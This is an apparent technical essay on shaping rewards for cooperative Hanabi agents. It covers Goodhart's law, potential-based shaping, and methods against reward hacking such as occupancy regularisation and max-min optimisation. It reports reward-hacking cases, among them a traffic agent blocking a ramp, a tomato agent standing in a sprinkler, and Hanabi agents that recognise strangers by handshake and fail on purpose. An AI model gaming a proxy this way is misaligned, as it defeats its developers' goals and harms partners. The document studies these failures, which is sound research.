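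Explaining moves beforehand keeps that strength but takes up people's time. H-Group's members do this by agreeing on conventions before a game, and the size of the group's guide gives some idea of the effort. The Gentleman's Discard appears only at level 10, and that chapter refers to players at level 23. People wrote these conventions for other people, with a reason for each. A convention that a neural network picked up in self-play may have no reason anyone could state, so a partner would have to memorise it.

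An explanation after the move would be less work for the partner. Ross Allen, one of the researchers, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that he expected people to trust an agent more if they could ask why it had made a move, even if its decisions stayed the same. The 2021 experiment did not test this. Explanations would also make trust a worse guide to the quality of play, because a convincing one could restore confidence after a real blunder as easily as after a brilliant move.

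## Combining the measures into one training reward

Each AI-only measure has some weakness that training could exploit if a developer rewarded it alone. Siu and colleagues suggest adding several measures to the task score, with their regression results as a guide to how much each should count. A blend may be harder to game, because a trick that raises one measure may lower another or cost the team points. If $J$ is the game score and $m_1, m_2, \dots$ are the measures, the agent would maximise

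$$J + \sum_k w_k m_k$$

To try this, a developer has to turn each measure into a reward for individual moves, choose the weights $w_k$, and decide whose games to compute the measures from.

### From game statistics to single moves

The game score already works as a reward for single moves, but the other measures are statistics over many games. For action entropy, a developer can use the bonus $-\ln p(a)$, which is larger for actions the agent rarely takes. For a count such as G1, the developer can penalise the agent each time it discards a card it knows to be playable. Instantaneous coordination is harder to turn into a reward because ratings peaked at a middle value. The developer would have to reward closely linked moves while the agent was below the peak and penalise them once it was above.

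A rate is a count divided by the number of moves, so a program can calculate it exactly only when the game is over. Giving a fixed amount of reward per move avoids the wait, but the total then grows with the length of the game. Because $-\ln p(a)$ is never negative, an agent could increase its total by prolonging the game. Subtracting the agent's current average from every bonus removes this incentive, since a typical extra move then adds nothing to the total.

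Converting the published slopes to single moves also shows how large they are. With RandomBot excluded, the predicted teamwork rating rises by 27.2 points per nat of action entropy, by 1.05 per point of self-play score and by 0.64 per percentage point of G3 moves (playing a card the agent knows to be playable). It falls by about 9 points per percentage point of G1 moves. For an agent that makes 32 moves in a game, the effects per move are as follows.

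| Change in one game | Change in predicted rating |
|---|---|
| One more point scored | +1.05 |
| One more G3 play | +2.0 |
| One more G1 discard | −28 |
| Swapping an action that makes up 10% of moves for one that makes up 1% | +2.0 |

At these rates, a single G1 discard subtracts more than the 26 rating points that separate a perfect game from a score of zero. A card that the agent plays with certainty adds about three points (one for the score and two for G3), while a card it plays on an inferred hint adds one. Training on this reward would strongly favour slow, explicit hints. Siu and colleagues never proposed rewarding agents per move at these rates. The slopes describe differences between agents' averages, and the table shows the result of copying them directly into a reward.

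### Whose games supply the statistics

Siu and colleagues computed the measures from games between every pairing of agents in their collection. In self-play training, an agent plays only with a copy of itself, so its action-response entropy and instantaneous coordination would be measured without any other partners. The two copies can also raise these measures through habits that no other partner shares.

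A fixed pool of partners would match the original measurements more closely, but the agent would learn the conventions of that pool. Bots trained on human games would be closer to the intended partners, though training them requires records of those games, which the proposal was meant to do without.

Many methods keep an agent's choices partly random during training and make it greedy afterwards. Action entropy measured during training may then overstate the variety that people will see, so the developer should measure entropy on the finished policy.

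Some bonuses that look like action entropy measure something else. Sheng and Paleja, for example, rewarded each Overcooked agent for choosing actions that the other teams in training rarely chose in the same situation. An agent could earn this bonus by doing much the same thing all game, as long as agents on other teams did something different. The program then averaged the bonuses across the team, so each agent also benefited from its teammates' unusual choices.

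### Weights from separate regressions

Regression slopes are appealing because they put all the measures on one scale, in rating points. But each slope comes from a separate regression that leaves out the other measures. If two measures rise and fall together, both slopes reflect the same difference in ratings, and adding them counts it twice.

The information measures overlap heavily. Across the seven agents other than RandomBot, action entropy correlates with action-response entropy at about 0.93, with context independence at −0.90 and with instantaneous coordination at −0.72.

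The usual remedy is a joint regression, which estimates all the slopes at once. Siu and colleagues tried this and found the results unstable. To see why, suppose two measures are equal for every agent tested, and the rating rises by 10 points when both rise by one unit. Separate regressions give each measure a slope of 10, so together they predict a rise of 20. A joint regression cannot determine whether the weights should be 5 and 5, 10 and 0, or 30 and −20, because all three pairs fit the ratings equally well. Training on the last pair would reward an agent for raising one measure while lowering the other, which no agent in the sample had done.

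The two entropy measures have a correlation of 0.93. A joint regression can separate them in principle, but the uncertainty in each slope is almost three times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. Having only seven agents is a worse problem, because a formula with a constant and six slopes can usually fit their average ratings exactly, whatever those ratings are. With all ten measures, infinitely many sets of weights would fit perfectly, even if hundreds more participants rated the same agents.

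Even the separate slopes depend heavily on which agents are included. Adding RandomBot reverses the sign of the slope for action entropy. For G3, adding it nearly doubles the slope, from 0.64 to 1.21 rating points per percentage point, and the paper's text gives the higher figure.

### What the slopes would trade

Using the slopes as reward weights would let an agent make up for bad moves with more varied play. An increase of 0.1 nats in action entropy adds 2.7 points to the predicted rating. That cancels the 2.7 points lost when G1 moves increase by 0.3 percentage points, or about one more such discard in every ten games.

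An agent could easily gain the 0.1 nats. In the earlier example, an agent that spread its discards evenly over all five positions gained 0.32 nats. That would offset almost one percentage point of G1 moves, about twice the highest rate among the seven agents. Discarding from arbitrary positions would also tend to produce more G1 moves, but the gain could offset the resulting loss in reward.

RandomBot provides a more extreme case. Its action entropy is 2.912 nats and its G3 rate is 0.045. Suppose a programmer adds a filter, so that whenever RandomBot is about to discard a card it knows to be playable, it picks another legal move at random. Its G1 rate is now zero, and the filter should barely affect the other two measures. Leaving out the constants, which are the same for every agent, its total is

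$$27.2 \times 2.912 + 63.6 \times 0.045 - 900 \times 0 \approx 82.1$$

Here the G1 and G3 slopes apply to rates written as fractions. The same sum for Other-Play is about 80.5, so the altered RandomBot ranks 1.6 points higher. RandomBot gains 4.8 points from its higher action entropy, while Other-Play leads by only about 3.2 points on the other two measures combined. But the filter does not stop RandomBot from playing cards blindly, and it would still lose almost every game.

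The proposed blend also includes a task score, which helps only if it carries enough weight. If its weight is the slope for inter-algorithm cross-play, 0.109 rating points per game point, RandomBot loses its lead and the two agents roughly tie. With the self-play slope instead, RandomBot falls about 22 points behind.

Smaller trades of the same kind remain attractive. An action entropy difference of 0.1 nats is worth 2.6 game points at the self-play slope and 25 points, a perfect score, at the inter-algorithm slope.

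### Blends that researchers have trained on

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained agents on the blend that Siu and colleagues suggested and then tested them with people. The closest is Sheng and Paleja's influence-based method, which added weighted bonuses to the task reward for both the final agent and its practice partners, and included a human test.

The researchers chose each measure's weight based on the measure's typical size, without using human ratings. The influence reward averaged about a thousandth of a point per step, so they multiplied it by 5. The diversity bonus was usually between 0.5 and 1.7, so they multiplied it by 0.01. Over a 400-step game, the weighted diversity bonus adds roughly two to seven points, compared with 20 for serving one soup. A developer who wants to change how a skilled agent plays would need larger weights.

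Other researchers use blended rewards only to produce practice partners. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) gave each partner its own hidden preferences in Overcooked by rewarding it for a weighted sum of events, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, with weights drawn at random. Many sets of weights produced nearly the same behaviour, so they kept only a varied selection. They combined these partners with others trained on the game reward, then trained the final agent to earn the game reward with all of them.

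In a kitchen where onion soup was the more efficient choice, this agent averaged 277.9 points with a scripted partner that cooked only tomatoes. Agents from three other methods averaged at most 23.3 because they kept adding onions. Sixty people, divided among five kitchens, also ranked the four agents by how helpful they were during free play and clearly preferred this one.

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) uses the same construction on a smaller scale, with 12 partners that each have their own weights for events connected with cooking, moving items or fetching ingredients. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalised partners for entering certain situations, which forced them to find other ways to do the task. The final agent again learned from the unaltered reward. In a game where four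 agents must reach four different goals, agents from separate runs averaged 957 points together, compared with 236 for the next best method.

These successes offer little support for putting a blend of measures into the final agent's reward. An unusual weight in a practice partner's reward gives the agent one more unusual partner to learn to work with, but the same weight in the final agent's reward would shape how it behaves with people.

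### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Developers often add rewards just to speed up learning, and want the best policy to stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this is safe for a single agent. The developer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

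$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which determines how much future rewards count. Over a game of $T$ steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero at the end of every game, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent's choices cannot affect its starting situation, so the extra reward adds the same amount to every policy's total and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged.

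Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of added rewards to violations of this rule. In one case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for moving towards its goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus on every lap. A potential-based reward subtracts as much for riding away from the goal as it adds for riding back, so the agent gains nothing by completing a loop.

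The final agent's bonus in Sheng and Paleja's method breaks the rule in the same way. It depends on a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the current game resembles those of strong teams. At every step, the agent receives half of any rise in this score over the next ten steps, but loses nothing if the score falls. A lasting rise is therefore counted ten times. If the score kept switching between 0.4 and 0.6, staying at each level for at least ten steps, the agent would gain about 1 point from every rise. The researchers ignored falls to keep training stable. The incentive to make the score rise and fall repeatedly is small compared with the 20 points for a soup, but it would grow if the bonus were given more weight.

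The result extends to several agents. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, gave each player $i$ its own potential:

$$F_i(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s)$$

They proved that the game keeps exactly the same Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. They also proved the converse result that any added reward without this form may change the equilibria of some game, though not necessarily of every game.

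The potential can depend on the situation but not on the other players' choices. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example that breaks this condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Adding the other player's reward to each player's own changes the game, making mutual cooperation the only equilibrium.

A potential-based reward preserves a game's equilibria, but it can affect which one the agents learn. In Hanabi, for example, each of the 120 versions of a five-colour code can be part of an equilibrium. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that such rewards may improve or worsen the performance of several agents. A developer could try to use one to guide agents towards hints that people understand, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will work.

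### Why the blend has to break the rule

A potential-based reward cannot discourage G1 moves in the way the blend is meant to. Suppose the potential is the number of cards that players know to be playable, with $\gamma = 1$. A hint that identifies a playable card earns one extra point. The player then loses that point whether they discard the card or play it, because both moves remove it from the hand. Apart from any effects on other cards, the extra reward is therefore the same for the blunder and the correct play.

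A real G1 penalty must make the total reward depend on how often the agent makes the penalised discards, so it cannot be potential-based. A bonus for action entropy cannot be potential-based either, because two policies can start from the same situation and earn different total bonuses. The entropy bonus also depends on the agent's past habits, so the reward for the same move changes as the agent learns.

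The blended reward is meant to change which policy scores highest. The policy that scores highest on the original reward may be one that people dislike, and the blend can help only by favouring a different one. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a way to convert a bonus into potential-based form, and another method that gradually reduces the bonus to zero during training. Both preserve the original goal, so they are useful when a bonus is only meant to help the agent learn. Here they would remove the intended effect, except where the bonus happened to influence which of several equally good policies the agent found.

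When a developer deliberately changes the reward so that a different policy scores highest, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, and that policy may be the wrong one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that arbitrary rewards for individual agents may encourage free-riding or "stabilise undesirable conventions".

### Limits and tie-breaks

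A weighted sum lets an agent trade any measure for any other at a fixed rate. The alternative is to set limits. For example, a developer could require an agent to score within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best known score $J^*$, then choose the agent with the highest value of some measure $m$ among those that qualify:

$$\max_\pi\; m(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \ge J^* - \varepsilon$$

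If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the measure only breaks ties. The table shows the difference for three hypothetical Hanabi agents. Its last column weights self-play score and action entropy by their published slopes.

| Agent | Self-play score | Action entropy | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24.0 | 2.70 | 98.6 |
| B | 23.8 | 2.74 | 99.5 |
| C | 20.0 | 2.90 | 99.9 |

A has the highest score, but the weighted sum ranks C first because its actions are more varied, even though it scores four points less per game. If the developer instead requires at least 23.5 points and then chooses the remaining agent with the highest action entropy, the choice is B. C's score is below that minimum, so it is excluded however varied its actions are.

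Hanabi seems well suited to this approach, because most of the seven agents scored within about a point of one another in self-play while people's ratings of them varied widely. But a strict minimum score can exclude a good partner; a minimum of 23 points would reject OBL level 1, although people liked the OBL agents.

Limits can apply to the behavioural measures as well. A developer might allow at most one G1 discard in 100 games and otherwise maximise the score. Training can enforce this with a penalty whose weight adjusts itself, a technique that Kang and colleagues mention among methods for keeping agents safe. If $g(\pi)$ is the agent's G1 rate and $c$ is the limit, the agent maximises

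$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(g(\pi) - c\big)$$

The program raises $\lambda$ while the rate of bad moves is above the limit and lowers it while the rate is below the limit, though $\lambda$ never falls below zero. The reward is still a weighted sum at any moment, but the developer chooses the acceptable rate and the program finds the weight. Once the agent stays within the limit with $\lambda$ at zero, manipulating the count no longer increases its reward.

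The developer could set both a minimum and a maximum for action entropy. The seven agents ranged from 2.560 to 2.821 nats, so restricting new agents to that range would exclude the altered RandomBot at 2.912. An agent could still reach the upper end by scattering its discards, and a minimum self-play score would not rule out private codes. Limits keep an agent from pushing a measure too far, but they do not make it a better guide to what people like.

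Developers can also put off choosing the weights. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, uses rewards that keep a separate number for each objective. With such rewards, a developer could train several agents that balance score, variety and bad moves differently, discard those that play badly, and have people try the rest. This would take far less human time than rating agents throughout training, and people would be judging the agents they might have to work with.

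## Why optimising a correlated measure can destroy the correlation

A developer who sets limits on a measure still has to decide how far an agent may move before the measure stops predicting what people like. That depends on why the measure correlated with people's preferences. A theorem also gives the amount of real improvement a correlation can guarantee, which is very little when the correlation is weak.

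### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimisation breaks the link between a proxy $M$ and a goal $G$: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can occur at once.

Regressional Goodhart occurs with any imperfect proxy. If $M$ equals $G$ plus random error, choosing the agent with the highest $M$ selects partly for a high $G$ and partly for a large positive error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. All the Hanabi measures have this weakness. With a correlation of 0.301, an agent two standard deviations above average in action entropy would have an expected rating only 0.6 standard deviations above average. A developer can correct for this by lowering the rating they predict from a high score, but if all the scores are equally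 noisy, the same agent still ranks first.

The harm an error does depends on how large it can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds little harm when errors are normally distributed. But if very large errors are much more common than very good agents, $M$ and $G$ can be negatively correlated among the top values of $M$. In that case, a fairly high score probably comes from a fairly good agent, but an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error. Hanabi scores and action entropy both have a maximum, so their errors cannot grow without limit.

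A measure with a maximum can still suffer from extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range where its relationship to the goal was observed. RandomBot, which had higher action entropy than any competent agent but the lowest ratings, is the clearest case so far. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In the first, the fitted relationship may have been too simple, like a straight line drawn through part of a curve. In the second, different rules may apply beyond some point, as when the relationship between height and wind speed changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere.

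Causal Goodhart occurs when a developer changes the proxy directly and the goal does not change with it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but padding an answer only makes it longer. In Hanabi, the training that gives OBL agents their clear hints may also make their play varied. An agent that simply varied its discards would match that variety without giving clearer hints. A cruder version is to change the measurement itself, as a teacher does by altering grades. An agent does something similar if it lowers its G2 rate, the share of moves in which it plays a card it knows to be unplayable, by losing games early.

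Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goal differs from the developer's. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras. The closest match here is the Hanabi agents that used handshakes to recognise strangers and then failed on purpose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its language models as unlikely to be capable of adversarial strategies. The Hanabi agents were far less capable in general, but they did not have to devise a plan, because training reinforced whatever lowered their scores with other agents.

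Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection by the proxy, so they can occur even when a developer is just choosing among finished agents. Training on the proxy adds the causal and adversarial forms. A measure that works well enough for discarding bad agents may therefore fail as a reward.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

The four forms explain how a proxy fails, but not how badly it must fail for the result to count as reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes defining reward hacking by comparing the trained agent with a base policy, a reference behaviour such as ordinary human driving.

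Let $R(s,a)$ be the true reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\tilde R(s,a)$ be the proxy reward. $J(\pi,R)$ is the average reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns under $R$, with earlier steps counting for more. The proxy is $r$-correlated with the true reward if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0$$

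This is the ordinary correlation coefficient over the situations and actions that come up under the base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$. Here $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards over the same situations and actions.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

$$J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$$

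In one traffic simulation, for example, a few automated cars share a motorway and its on-ramp with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. In normal driving, journeys are shorter when the average speed is higher. But an agent trained on average speed learned to stop its car on the ramp permanently, which let motorway traffic flow freely but trapped everyone behind the stopped car.

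Both parts of the definition are needed. Without the correlation, the exact opposite of the true reward would count as a hacked proxy, although nobody would have chosen it as a proxy. The base policy has to serve as a threshold because it would otherwise be unclear whether a mediocre result counts as hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that an earlier definition of an "unhackable" proxy admits only rescaled copies of the true reward.

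The definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches. Human drivers rarely park on an on-ramp, so the correlation between speed and journey time contains almost no information about what happens when one does.

Some AI-only measures fit this framework better than others. A penalty for discarding a card known to be playable is a reward for a single move, as the definition requires. Action entropy describes an agent's whole mix of moves, so to reward single moves a developer would have to use the bonus $-\ln p(a)$, with $p(a)$ fixed at the base policy's frequencies. The true reward is even harder to define for single moves, because participants in the Hanabi study rated whole blocks of games. They came closest to judging single moves when they used a button to flag questionable ones.

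### How much improvement a correlation guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves. It uses a policy's occupancy measure, $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, which is the share of its time that the policy spends in situation $s$ taking action $a$, again with earlier steps counting for more. The chi-squared divergence measures how far a new policy has moved from the base policy:

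$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}}) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}$$

The chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the base policy is zero if nothing has changed. If half of what the base policy does becomes 50% more common and the other half becomes 50% less common, the divergence is 0.25. If the new policy does something that the base policy never does, it is infinite.

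Let $g$ be the policy's gain in true reward over the base policy, in units of $\sigma_R$, and let $z$ be its gain in proxy reward, in units of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. As long as the divergence $\chi^2$ is finite, the bound is

$$g \;\ge\; \frac{z - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

Both gains are therefore measured in standard deviations. The subtracted square-root term grows as the policy moves away from the base and shrinks as the correlation $r$ approaches 1.

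In the proof, both rewards are in standard units, so the proxy equals $r$ times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the base policy, this remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance $1-r^2$. A policy with chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ from the base policy can raise the average remainder by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

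By the same reasoning, the proxy gain can be at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which is half a standard deviation when the divergence is 0.25. The most efficient policy reaches this maximum by taking each action more or less often in proportion to its proxy reward. The table shows what the theorem guarantees for this policy and for one with a slightly smaller proxy gain at the same divergence.

| Correlation $r$ | Deduction | Guaranteed true gain if the proxy gain is 0.5 | Guaranteed true gain if the proxy gain is 0.4 |
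|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.08 | −0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the theorem guarantees even the most efficient policy only about 0.08 standard deviations of true improvement, compared with 0.31 at a correlation of 0.9. At 0.3, a policy must achieve over 95% of the largest possible proxy gain before any improvement is guaranteed. A negative figure means only that the theorem cannot rule out a fall in the true reward.

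A correlation of 0.3 is about the size of the best ones in the Hanabi study, but those are computed over people's ratings of different agents, while the theorem's $r$ is computed over the situations and actions of one base policy. The example therefore gives a sense of scale but cannot be used to predict what would happen to a Hanabi agent trained on action entropy.

### Staying near familiar situations

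The bound suggests a way to train on an imperfect proxy. Instead of maximising the proxy alone, the agent maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

This is called occupancy regularisation. The penalty for moving away from the base policy grows as the correlation weakens. An agent that copies the base policy scores the same as the base policy, so the best solution cannot be a hacked one if $r$ is right. But improvement is not certain. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero.

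Nobody can calculate the divergence exactly in a large task, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the agent's situations and actions from those of the base policy. The agent loses reward for any move that the network easily identifies as the agent's, because the base policy rarely makes such moves.

They tested the method on the traffic task and four others. In one, an agent chose lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, with a proxy that left out the rules' political downsides. In another, an agent gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a proxy that emphasised the cost of insulin over health. In the next, an agent watered tomatoes in a small grid world, where standing in a sprinkler made every plant look watered. The last task was to train a language model on the scores of a small reward model, with a much larger reward model providing the "true" score.

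The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands. Both penalties use the chi-squared divergence.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
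| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as for actions | – |

Training on the proxy alone produced a policy worse than the base policy in every task, and 25 times worse in traffic. With the occupancy penalty, the trained policy was better than the base policy in every task. In traffic and insulin, it achieved about 85% of the gain from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11%, perhaps because the proxy has no term for political cost and so gives the agent no reason to reduce it.

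A penalty on action probabilities compares what the two policies would do in the same situation. It is the usual choice for language models, where each prompt is a separate problem and the two penalties are equivalent. In longer tasks, small changes add up. An agent that gives slightly less insulin each time looks much like the base policy at every step, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, training with this penalty did not improve on the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost any penalty of this kind can reward a change that lowers the true reward.

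The same thing could happen in Hanabi. Suppose an agent makes 32 moves in a game and loses a bomb on 3% of them. Ignoring its partner's mistakes, it has a 7% chance of losing all three bombs. If it takes slightly more risks and loses a bomb on 8% of its moves, that chance rises to 48%. Its action probabilities have changed by only five percentage points, but it is now often in games that are about to end.

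The choice of divergence also matters. The usual penalty for language models is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows with the logarithm of how much more common an output has become. An output that is 100 times more common counts for about 4.6 in the Kullback–Leibler divergence and about 100 in the chi-squared divergence. Average scores under the two penalties were close, at 16.81 and 16.94. But in one of the five runs with the Kullback–Leibler penalty, the trained model's answers beat the base model's only 12% of the time, compared with 52% in the worst run with the chi-squared penalty.

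These results depend on a good choice of $\lambda$. The table reports each penalty at the setting that scored best on the true reward, which a developer would not have. In the traffic task, a penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. A penalty that is too strong is usually safer than one that is too weak, but in the insulin task the strongest setting gave −113.3, well below the base policy. In theory a strong penalty should keep the agent close to the base policy, so the problem is probably the network's estimate of the divergence.

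### Training for the worst reward that fits

A correlation of 0.3 is compatible with many different true rewards, some of them much less favourable to a given policy than others. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all rewards that have correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, the agent solves

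$$\max_\pi \min_{R\in\mathcal{R}} J(\pi,R)$$

The worst reward has an exact formula, so the program does not have to search for it. With $z$ again standing for the proxy gain, the guaranteed true gain becomes

$$r\,z - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - z^2}$$

This bound is tighter. For the most efficient policy in the earlier example, $z$ is 0.5 and $\chi^2$ is 0.25, so the second term is zero. The guarantee rises from 0.08 to 0.15 standard deviations at $r = 0.3$, and from 0.31 to 0.45 at $r = 0.9$. The second term now covers only changes that did not help raise the proxy, since those are where a hidden loss could be.

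Liu and colleagues compared this max-min method with occupancy regularisation on the same five tasks. They rescaled the rewards so that the base policy scores 0. The worst-case columns leave out anything the base policy never does, because the worst reward for such behaviour has no lower limit.

| Task | True reward, occupancy regularisation | True reward, max-min | Worst case, occupancy regularisation | Worst case, max-min |
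|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min method had the better worst case in every task. It also avoided reward hacking in the pandemic task, where occupancy regularisation fell below the base policy in these runs. But Liu and colleagues also trained the network that estimates the divergence for longer, and this simpler change explains part of the improvement. With that change alone, occupancy regularisation scored 1.18 in the pandemic task, almost as much as the max-min method.

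All the worst-case figures are negative, whereas the base policy would score 0, so the max-min method would have done better on its own worst-case objective by leaving the base policy unchanged. Yet the true reward improved in all five tasks. The worst reward that fits a correlation is evidently much harsher than a realistic one, and training did not find the best policy even for that worst case.

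A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. A developer who has several AI-only measures but does not know how much each should count is in this position. Liu and colleagues tried this version on two tasks, and its worst case was positive in both, at 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. When they allowed the worst-case reward to use features missing from the proxy, these figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17. In Hanabi, the clarity of an agent's hints could be such a feature.

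The max-min method is more cautious than occupancy regularisation, but it earned less true reward in traffic, tomatoes and the language model task. It also took longer to train, at about 10 hours instead of 5 in traffic and 37 instead of 7 in the insulin task, mostly because the second network was trained for longer.

The developer also has to choose $r$, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. They tried nine values and generally favoured those with the best worst-case result, a criterion that at least does not require the true reward. The choice can determine whether the trained policy beats the base policy. In the tomato task, values from 0.2 to 0.6 gave true rewards between 6.65 and 8.24, compared with 5.96 for the base policy, but values of 0.1 and of 0.7 or more gave about 1 or less.

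### The choice of base policy

Every guarantee in this framework is relative to the base policy, so it is of little use if the base policy is a bad partner. Laidlaw and colleagues had sensible base policies available. Their traffic policy imitated a standard model of human driving, their insulin policy imitated an expert-tuned controller, and their pandemic policy drew partly on what real governments had done.

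The natural base for a cooperative agent is the way people play with one another. It would keep the agent in situations that people recognise, and a measure that correlates with human liking there would have a reasonable chance of continuing to do so. But this requires recordings of human games, which AI-only measures were meant to make unnecessary.

An AI agent can serve as a base without any human data, but the penalty then keeps a new agent close to the base agent's conventions as well as its skill. Suppose a tenth of a base agent's moves follow a red hint. After such a hint, it plays its first card 99% of the time and its second card 1% of the time. A new agent that swaps these two probabilities and changes nothing else has a chi-squared divergence of about 9.7, nearly 40 times that in the worked example. At $r = 0.3$, its proxy reward would have to rise by about three standard deviations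 before the theorem guaranteed any improvement. The penalty would be just as large if people found the new meaning more natural.

The situations an agent meets also depend on its partner. Two copies of an AI agent may never leave the situations in which the measure worked. A person who gives hints for other reasons will lead the game into different situations, even if the agent's policy has not changed. The divergence measured in training does not cover those games.

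OBL level 1 would make a better base than some other AI agents because it takes hints literally, has few arbitrary conventions to preserve, and belongs to the family that people in the Hanabi study liked best. But staying close to it would make it harder for the agent being trained to learn the implied meanings that experienced players rely on.

A written description of human conventions may be a cheaper substitute for recorded games. Chirra and colleagues' hybrid agent benefited from such a description, but the theorem does not cover it, because training pulled the agent towards the actions of a policy written from the description rather than towards that policy's occupancy measure. The approach also assumes that the eventual partner knows the conventions described, and most of the beginners in the 2025 study probably did not.

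## Whether the measures carry over to human partners

Human partners lose trust, change their approach, differ in skill and want a share of the work, and very little of this occurs in AI-only games. Penalising an agent for straying from a base policy can keep it from gaming a measure based on those games, but it cannot make the measure fit human partners.

### What AI partners do not do

Suppose a Hanabi agent discards a card that its partner has just given it a hint about. An AI partner with a fixed policy will start the next game the same way it started this one, but a person may decide that giving this agent hints is pointless. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, some participants gave up on working with Other-Play, which left the agent with a kind of partner it had not trained with.

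People who share control of a task with a machine can also take work back from it. Simmons and colleagues describe operators who reclaim large parts of the job because they distrust the machine or don't want the effort of predicting it, until one of the two is doing nearly everything. An AI-only score credits the machine with its full share of the work, including work that such an operator would not let it do.

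In the spacecraft-landing game that Simmons and colleagues use, one partner fires the main engine and the other fires the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. This division keeps both partners involved, but it also prevents the game from showing how often people would have taken over if they could.

The same researchers give simulated partners some human limits without collecting human data. Their practice partners react 140 to 190 milliseconds late on average, need another 120 to 150 milliseconds before the next action, and miss small changes in speed and angle. The 45 partners differ in their delays and in how small a change they can detect, but not in trust or in their ideas about how to play. In early results, these partners played more like real people than unconstrained agents did, and agents that trained with them matched the best rival methods in cross-play.

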